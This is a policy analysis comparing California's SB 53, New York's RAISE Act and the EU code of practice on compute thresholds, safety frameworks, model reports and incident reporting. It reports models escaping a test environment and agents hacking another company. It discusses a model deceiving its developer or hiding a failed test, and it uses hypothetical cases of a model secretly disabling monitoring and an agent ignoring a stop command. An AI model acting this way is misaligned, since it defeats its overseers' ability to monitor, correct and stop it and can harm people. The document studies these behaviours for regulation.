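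A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations under three sets of assumptions about investment and competition.

| Epoch AI's scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after disappointing progress | About 10 | 61 |
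| Median: recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

These figures count models, not companies, and one company may train many. They exclude models that developers never reveal and count versions built on the same original training run as one model. The state laws can require a separate report for each substantially modified version, so there could be more reports than models counted here.

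In the median scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, growth takes about a year and a half to cover the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. Epoch's model counts fit this fairly well, since it found 33 models above the European threshold in mid-2025 and expected about 30 above the American one at the start of 2027.

The conservative scenario is the closest of the three to a plateau, but the number of covered models still grows sixfold in three years because computing power keeps getting cheaper while the compute threshold stays fixed. Many of the newly covered models would be no more capable than ones companies had already reported on, so governments would probably learn less from each additional report. The revenue test limits the burden somewhat by exempting smaller developers from the heavier duties.

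If AI progress speeds up through larger training runs, the most capable models will stay well above the threshold. But if it speeds up because AI systems doing AI research find more efficient ways to train, dangerous models could start to fall below it. Suppose a capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations to produce today and the requirement halves every year. In three years it would take 5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. The first developers to reach the capability would have had to report on it, while later ones might not. California's legislators anticipated something like this, acknowledging in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation.

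The EU's test partly adjusts itself to the pace of AI progress because it compares a model with the most advanced current ones. When progress is fast, developers that fall behind have a better case for an exemption. If progress stalls, followers catch up with the leaders and lose that argument, so more models would keep their systemic-risk status.

### When training compute is a poor guide

Reinforcement learning makes total training computation harder to define. The model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For the model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than 5 trillion tokens of attempts would be enough to cross the American threshold, if those operations count. The Commission says providers should count the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples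 they throw away, and the same reasoning seems to apply to these attempts. Reinforcement learning counts under the state laws, but they don't specify whether that includes generating the attempts.

None of the thresholds counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. Models often do better on hard problems if they write out long chains of reasoning or try several approaches. A model that writes 100,000 tokens before answering, instead of 1,000, uses roughly a hundred times as much computation, but its training compute is unchanged. Epoch normally infers undisclosed training compute from test scores, but it would not do so for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra computation used in answering may change the relationship between scores and training compute.

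The third problem is distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Curl points out that a student can rival its teacher after far less training. According to A&O Shearman, New York's original law covered some distilled models if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, but the amended text has no such clause. The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

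Curl worries that a company could train a large teacher model and release only a student model that falls below the compute threshold. Training the teacher would still make the company a frontier developer under SB 53, and if it were large enough, it would have to tell Cal OES about risks from using the teacher internally. But it would not have to produce a model report for the student or report incidents involving it. If a different company trained the student, that company might have no duties at all. Curl suggests counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total, but concedes that the teacher's compute may be hard to trace.

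### Regulating companies instead of models

Because of these problems, some people favor rules that cover companies based on what they do, regardless of the size of any one model. Under Curl's mixed proposal, California would count all the compute behind a model, but only a company with a substantial AI development business could be a frontier developer. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

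A legislature could go further and replace the compute test with a spending test, which would cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. Much of what the safety frameworks address, such as who can access model weights and who approves a release, concerns the company as a whole rather than individual models. A spending test would also be harder to avoid through distillation, and it would not depend on how a developer splits its compute between training models and answering queries.

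The main objection to a company test is that a small company can release a dangerous model. It might inexpensively fine-tune a capable open-weight model to remove the safeguards. The test would also have to specify which of a large developer's many models need reports, so it would still need a way to sort models.

SB 53 lists factors to consider in choosing a definition, including whether developers can tell in advance that it applies to them and whether outsiders can check. Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but outsiders have trouble checking it. Epoch's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations, an error that large would give either 4.4 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26, which are on opposite sides of the American threshold. Revenue is easier to check for companies that publish accounts, but nobody knows the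 final figure until the year ends. Research spending is often private, and a company has some freedom in what it calls AI research.

Curl's mixture looks most useful if AI progress stalls, because cheap compute could then bring ordinary businesses under laws written for AI developers. It does much less about small developers that reach dangerous capabilities with little compute, which is the bigger concern if progress speeds up. The European Commission can address that concern more directly by designating individual models, provided it notices them in time.

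### Changing the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department took public comments until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The statute lets the department only make recommendations, though Curl writes that it can update the definition of a frontier model. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

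The New York office has broad power to write rules, but the amended statute itself sets the compute and revenue thresholds and does not expressly let the office change them. The office's first annual report, with any recommended amendments, is due on 1 January 2028.

The European Commission has the most freedom to change the criteria for coverage. It can change the EU's compute threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act, a way of updating parts of an EU law without passing a new one.

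| Rules | Compute line | Who can change it | First scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 10^26 | Legislature | Recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 10^26 | Legislature | Report due on 1 January 2028 |
| EU | 10^25, or designation | Commission | The Commission's guidelines set no date |

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that any federal version of SB 53 should let an agency adjust which models and developers it covers. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can probably correct an outdated definition, but Congress can take years even when most people agree on the change. Even in California, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 to act on the state's first recommendations would normally not take effect until January 2028. That delay would do little harm if AI progress stalled, but on Epoch's median trend, the largest training run would grow more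 than fourfold in the meantime.

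## Published safety frameworks and model reports

These rules mostly require covered companies to write documents. In California, companies must publish their safety frameworks and model reports, but their summaries of internal-use risks are confidential. Signatories of the EU code have to write much more, but they send it to the AI Office, and the public sees little of it.

### What a developer writes in California

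SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, requires a company's safety framework to cover ten topics. The company has to describe the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, and how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Other topics include outside assessments, security for unreleased model weights, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

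The framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it seldom uses outside assessors. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but removed it from the final text.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the public may not learn of a weaker safeguard until a month after the company adopts it.

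Developers must publish a model report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took to follow the framework. A company can put all this in the system card or model card it already publishes, the technical document that usually accompanies a release.

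A company must publish a model report when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model that only the company's staff use therefore needs no report, however long they use it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to extend the law to models still in training, after two of its models escaped a test environment.

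Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could ask for that version, but the statute provides no routine check on whether a redaction was justified.

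The company sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis of the amended bill.

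The summaries may not reach other parts of government either. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. That provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, and Cal OES's required annual report covers only incidents. It isn't clear that legislators would learn of anything alarming in a summary.

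New York's amended law copies California's framework, release report and three-monthly summaries. The original RAISE Act had nothing like the release report, but it did require developers to detail their testing procedures and name senior staff responsible for compliance, as Cooley notes. The amendments replaced that list with California's. The new disclosure statement covers developers' corporate names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their models. New York's office may share risk summaries with other government bodies.

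### What the AI Office receives

The EU code has stricter requirements for what a framework contains. Its text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to divide each main risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The framework must state which safeguards each tier requires and why the remaining risk would be acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguards that fail.

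For each risk with tiers, it also has to include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. California doesn't require such estimates. They could be unusually useful to a government that doesn't know whether AI progress will speed up or stall, because they come from the people who plan the training runs. If several companies started pushing their dates back, the AI Office would have early evidence of a plateau.

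Signatories reassess the framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market. The assessment must record any failure by the company to follow the framework, and the reasons. Each update includes a changelog. The AI Office gets unredacted access within five business days after the company confirms a framework or an update.

The model report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and how the model's scores compare with people's where applicable. The company attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

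The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions that include models whose capabilities, behavior and uses haven't changed. Companies would therefore have somewhat less paperwork if progress stalled.

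The public sees little of these frameworks and reports. CSET (2025), a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that companies have to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps assess or reduce the risk. CSET considers this a significant loss of public scrutiny.

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
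| Who reads the framework | Anyone, with redactions | AI Office, unredacted |
| Risk thresholds | Company describes its own | Company sets its own, but they must be measurable and justified |
| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days | Sent to the AI Office with a changelog within five business days |
| Model report | Public summary by release | Full report to the AI Office by release, with test samples |
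| Internal use | Confidential summary to Cal OES, normally every three months | Covered in the framework and model report |

### What companies already published

Much of the documentation that California's SB 53 requires existed before the law. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. At least 12 had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists features these voluntary frameworks share, including evaluation schedules, internal and external oversight, and procedures for updates. SB 53 requires similar material.

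The law's benefit therefore depends on what it changed, and some evidence suggests that companies added material. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Google DeepMind's updated framework had added sections on manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and internal deployment. SB 53 requires companies to address internal use, and the EU code requires signatories always to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. But the companies had other reasons to expand their frameworks, since their models were becoming more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers adding such sections during 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

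In December 2025, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. The risk-management group SaferAI graded Anthropic's commitments using the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If California can hold Anthropic only to the compliance framework, the state can enforce only the less comprehensive commitments.

The law probably does more to stop companies from falling behind on disclosure. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Since January 2026, doing the same has been illegal for a frontier developer. Companies also seem to disclose less over time when disclosure is voluntary. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that Meta's transparency score had halved in a year and that Mistral's had fallen by more than two-thirds.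 Changes to the index explain part of these drops, but it also found cases in which companies had stopped disclosing things they once disclosed.

This protection could also matter if AI progress stalls. If people stop worrying about severe risks because models have stopped improving, companies will have less reason to publish anything about those risks, even though the models already in use will be as dangerous as before.

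The internal-use summaries are the clearest example of information that the government has because of SB 53. They are confidential, so outsiders can't assess their quality.

### How good the documents are

Three assessments cover most of the large developers. The first two came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline. The third used evidence up to 3 June 2026, about five months after the law took effect.

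| Assessment | What it graded | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Transparency of 13 companies | 100 indicators | Average 41 out of 100; range 14 to 95 |
| SaferAI | 12 safety frameworks | 65 weighted criteria | Median 18%; range 8% to 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies | 37 indicators, seven expert reviewers | Best overall grade C+; framework grades from B- to F |

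The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored each document from 0% to 100% on every criterion and gave lower marks for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop risk management, and the paper describes them as aspirational.

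It may be fairer to compare companies' frameworks with what their competitors already do. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the overall score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. The ceiling was 51%, nearly three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
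| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow established practices from other industries. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A legislature could reasonably require more on governance now. Setting limits on risk looks harder. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do it well.

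These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do better or worse in practice. A framework can also earn marks for having a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, but readers can check for favoritism because the reasoning behind all 780 individual scores is published. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as similar to parts of the EU code but didn't test compliance with it.

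Wan and colleagues cover far more than safety, including training data, energy use and the effects of models on the economy. The average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop probably overstates the decline, because they changed the indicators, added secretive companies such as xAI, and gathered information themselves for six companies that didn't submit reports. Even perfect compliance with SB 53 would do little to raise these scores, because the law doesn't require companies to disclose what they were most secretive about, which was training data, computing power and how people use the models.

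Signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies. Most of the difference came from information such as usage policies, which is not the focus of the safety chapter. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. They complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative and it was often unclear who could stop a release. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can override its own safety advisory group. Only Meta's overall grade had risen since the previous winter. This doesn't suggest a sudden improvement, but it is only weak evidence against the law because the overall grades also reflect things like military contracts.

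Mistral got an F because it has published no framework. But it signed the EU code, so it may have sent the AI Office a framework that the reviewers couldn't see. Public grades will increasingly have this problem as companies share more information confidentially under the code.

The reviewers were most critical of commitments that companies had weakened. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all softened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came too close to their red lines. SB 53 doesn't forbid such changes. At most, it requires a company to publish and justify them. This addresses a complaint from Stelling and colleagues that outsiders often can't tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

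### The evidence in model reports

A framework sets out what a company plans to do, and the model report should show what happened when the company tested a particular model. The main weakness of these reports is that readers often can't interpret the results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, describes two common gaps in reports. Some give a model's score with no human comparison. A score of 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting could be alarming if specialists get 40%, or trivial if they get 95%. Other reports cover only tests run with safeguards switched on. The model may then look harmless because it refuses to answer, but someone who got past the safeguards would have access to a much more dangerous model.

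Wan and colleagues found similar problems across the industry. Companies ran many evaluations but seldom gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. By the summer of 2026, none of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

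Internal use is another gap. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to internal deployment. It said outside testers did not finish until after "some period of broad internal use".

SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and results, so a company can comply without closing any of these gaps. The EU code addresses several of them by requiring human comparisons where they apply, details of the testing methods, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, but only the AI Office is guaranteed to see this information.

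### Who could act on them

Readers differ a good deal in what they need from these documents and what they can do with them.

The AI Office is best placed to act on what companies disclose, since it sees everything unredacted and can now enforce the rules. California's attorney general can compare what a company did with what it published. Cal OES can read the internal-use summaries, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a company to change its practices based on them.

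An insurer would want to know how likely a loss is and how large it could be. Stelling and colleagues found that no company publishes probability or severity scores for the risks it models, so an insurer could learn something about a company's general diligence from its framework but couldn't use it to set a price. Signatories of the EU code must estimate both probability and severity, but the estimates may be as rough as "moderate" or "critical", and insurers have no right to see them.

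A business choosing between AI models can use the lists of intended uses and restrictions, though it would normally get these from the supplier. Companies that build on open-weight models need different information, because altering a model can remove its safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist that includes two items SB 53 doesn't require: whether the developer repeated its safety tests after later rounds of training, and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards.

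A company's rivals may be the most attentive readers of its framework. A company that wants to improve its own framework can copy a competitor's, and once one developer commits to outside audits, the others find it harder to argue that audits are impractical. The peer ceiling shows how much there is to copy. But rivals can also learn how little they can get away with. Several frameworks let the company relax its own requirements if competitors don't apply similar ones, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers feared a race to the bottom. With clauses like these, publication could make companies less careful, which would count against the law's direct benefits. The danger is greater if AI progress speeds up, because falling a few months behind then hurts a company more.

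Researchers and watchdog groups can act on the documents now, as they showed within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

### Promises without a standard

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The framework called for special safeguards on such models against behavior such as deceiving developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Fortune).

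OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability, so it had relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

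The episode supports both sides of the main argument about these laws. Critics say California requires companies to state their intentions but sets no standard for them to meet. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* argues that effective regulation needs demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It rates the law against ten principles on a four-level scale, and the law gets no more than "partial" on any of them. It rates the law "vague" on safety because the law doesn't ban dangerous releases, and "partial" on transparency because companies must publish a lot but nobody checks whether readers understand it.

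The ratings depend heavily on the standard used. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) applied the same principles to an August 2025 version of the bill and gave it a 5 for both safety and transparency. That version included audit summaries, which the final law lacks, but the high safety score was based on safety protocols, risk assessments, capability thresholds and incident reporting, most of which survived. The later analysis seems to have applied a harder test, whether the law would prevent a catastrophe.

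The usual reply is that a published promise becomes enforceable. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment, but now it risks penalties. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report on the model, and SB 53 gave the complaint legal weight. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the law makes companies answerable for their own commitments but objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether they keep them. Enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

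A more serious problem is that enforcement rewards vague promises. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a commitment to a specific safeguard at a specific threshold. OpenAI had made a specific commitment, and its defense depended on the wording having two possible readings. If a company can also decide what its framework means in the document announcing a release, the framework won't constrain it much. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

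Other laws may sometimes be used to hold AI companies to their published safety policies. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53.

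The EU code partly sets a standard. Companies still choose how much risk to accept, but CSET notes that they must do so in advance, which makes it harder to move the limit when a profitable model exceeds it. The code also requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", so the standard should rise as the best companies improve. That would help most if progress is fast, since a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. If progress stalls, regulators would have time to write a fixed standard, and a law that still required only statements of intent would be harder to defend.

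California could ask for more detail without abandoning its approach. *Trust but Verify*, by lead writer Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make in implementing SB 53. But the statute gives Cal OES no general power to write rules about frameworks, so the state may have to rely on guidance, persuasion or a new bill. New York's office has broader rulemaking power. It could, for instance, propose that model reports include human comparisons and results from models without safeguards, which most of the companies it covers would already be preparing for the AI Office.

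## How incident reporting works

An incident report describes what went wrong, whereas safety frameworks and model reports set out what a company expects from its models. Before a regulator sees an incident report, the company has to notice the event, decide that it fits a legal definition and file on time. State and EU rules differ at each of these steps.

### Noticing the event

The EU code gives companies the most specific instructions for finding incidents. Under its text, published on the Future of Life Institute's page, signatories review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and companies that build on their models where to report problems. Signatories also have to keep records in advance, because the information that explains an incident is often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten it before anyone realizes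 something serious has happened.

California leaves detection to the companies. Large frontier developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they don't have to explain how they look for them. This is a weakness because the duty to report depends on what the company knows, so a developer that monitors its models closely will have more to report than a careless one.

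Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the agency must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. Outsiders are unlikely to see much of what the law covers, such as a model deceiving its developer in-house. Companies had little practice at reporting incidents before the law took effect. CalMatters (2025) noted that only three of the 13 in a recent Stanford study did so regularly.

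### What counts in California and New York

SB 53 defines four categories of critical safety incident, and each has a further condition.

| Category in SB 53 | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them | Death or bodily injury results |
| Harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The risk must meet the law's definition of catastrophic |
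| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Any bodily injury, even a minor one, is enough to make an incident in the weights or loss-of-control categories reportable. But if nobody gets hurt, a company does not have to report the theft of its weights, whoever has them. A thief can strip out the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely, so the harm may come long after the theft, and the company may never learn of that harm.

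The category for catastrophic risk is the least clear. On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk materializes only when the harm reaches the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But a regulator could argue that a smaller harm also counts if the same event might foreseeably have killed hundreds, since the category sets no minimum. One exclusion in the definition covers dangerous information from a model if people could find it in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model.

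Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer does not qualify. The exception for evaluations makes sense, because companies that had to report the results of their own deception tests might run fewer of them. Deciding whether deception has increased catastrophic risk takes a lot of judgment. A coding model that hides a failed test to finish its task is deceiving its developer, but the company could reasonably conclude that this does not make a catastrophe more likely.

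New York's law lists the same four categories, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What counts in Europe

The EU code sorts serious incidents by the harm they cause, and its thresholds are much lower. An incident qualifies if it involves a single death, serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as do serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights by a thief or by the model itself. A company has to report even if its model contributed only indirectly, or if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause.

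There is some doubt about whether a cybersecurity breach that hurts nobody must be reported. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not include such a breach among the harms it lists, according to the summary in OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The law firm Freshfields points out that this guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not the separate duty on general-purpose models. But the code gives priority to the AI Act's own definitions, so a company might still argue that a harmless theft of weights is not a serious incident. That argument would be weak, because the code sets a specific deadline for reporting exfiltration.

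### Four invented events

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. Suppose that a company covered by both state laws has also signed the EU code, and that one of its frontier models is involved in each of these events. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.)

| Event | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Not reportable | Report within 5 days |
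| During ordinary work, the model secretly disables its developer's monitoring | Report within 15 days, but only if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same test, 72 hours | Probably not reportable unless it leads to a listed harm or a serious breach |
| An agent enters another company's systems and causes $30 million in losses | Not reportable | Not reportable | Report within 5 days |
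| With the model's expert-level help, a user makes a nerve agent that kills six people | Not reportable on the natural reading | Not reportable on the natural reading | Report within 10 days |

The nerve agent case is the most surprising because the company wouldn't have to report it. The model did what the user asked, so the developer hasn't lost control of it, and six deaths fall far short of the catastrophic threshold. If another 45 people had serious injuries, the total would reach 51 and the company would have to report, unless the instructions were already available elsewhere. The states' 24-hour deadline for imminent danger wouldn't apply either, since it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The company would probably still call the police, but SB 53 would not require it to.

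The $30 million intrusion is not reportable because it falls short of the billion-dollar threshold and injures nobody. It would be reportable if the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. In a real intrusion in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A Cal OES official said that intrusion "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

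California and New York handle the disabled monitoring better than the EU code because they require developers to report a dangerous kind of deception even before it does any damage, when a warning is most useful. The code defines deception to include evading oversight, and a signatory would have to consider such behavior when assessing the model's risks, but the reporting commitment covers only harms and breaches.

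### When the clock starts

Each deadline runs from what the company knows, not from when the event occurs.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline | The clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determines that it occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did |
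| Both states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovers the risk |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same |

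The code allows twice as long for reporting a death as for reporting a cyberattack, probably so that authorities get the fastest warning when they can still limit the damage. An attack may be spreading to other networks, whereas it can take days to find out whether a model contributed to a death.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) identifies New York's "reasonable belief" standard as a key difference from California's law, SB 53. Suppose an agent running factory equipment ignores a command to stop, and a worker dies. On 3 March the developer learns enough to believe that it lost control of the model and that this caused the death. Its investigators confirm it on 20 March. New York's deadline is 6 March and the EU's is 13 March. California's deadline depends on when the company "discovered" the incident, which SB 53 doesn't define. It is 18 March if discovery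 means first having good reason to believe in the incident, but a company could count from the confirmation and say 4 April. A slow investigation might therefore give a company extra time to report.

If the agent was still running and could hurt someone else, both states would require the developer to warn an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency within 24 hours. That agency need not be the one that collects AI incident reports. Wiley notes that in New York the developer must still report to the new office within 72 hours.

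Short deadlines make companies report before they know much. In the first three days, the factory agent's developer might know which model was involved and that a worker had died, but not why the agent ignored the command. A regulator that treats the first report as complete could order the wrong remedy or blame the wrong part of the system. A 15-day report is likely to be more accurate, but if the same agent runs in 40 other factories, workers there could be at risk while the regulator waits for it.

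The EU code handles this by splitting the report into stages. After the initial report, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. An incident is resolved when the company has put the harm right, if possible, and dealt with the related risks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. If the factory developer filed on 13 March and resolved the incident on 30 April, its first update would be due by 10 April and its final report by 29 June.

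In both states, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. This matters more in New York, which could receive a hurried account after three days and nothing else. According to Wiley, New York's office may issue regulations requiring information gathered after a critical safety incident, so it can fill this gap.

### What the company files

California requires very little information in an incident report. The reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. The whole report could be a few paragraphs long, and the company can file it through a secure portal linked from Cal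 OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

The EU code lists nine items. Seven belong in the initial report, to the best of the company's knowledge:

- the start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available that shows its involvement
- the company's response
- anything it recommends that the authorities do

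The other two can come later. One is a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any related patterns the company has noticed while monitoring the model, including data on near misses. If the company doesn't yet know something, it says so in the report. It must keep its documentation for at least five years.

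The Commission published a template based on these items on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Providers of models with systemic risk can use it to show that they have met the AI Act's reporting duty. The template has at least one practical flaw. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm network act legal writes that it expected a field marking the report as initial, intermediate or final but found none.

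The root cause analysis is the most valuable item that California leaves out. An official who knows only that an agent kept running after a stop command can't tell whether other companies' agents are likely to do the same. That depends on whether the command never arrived, the model misinterpreted it, or the model interpreted it correctly but continued. Cal OES can ask the company for the cause, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require the company to answer.

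### Who can read the report

California exempts incident reports from public records requests. Before sharing one with other parts of government, Cal OES and the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters points out that even legislators may receive a version with the trade secrets removed.

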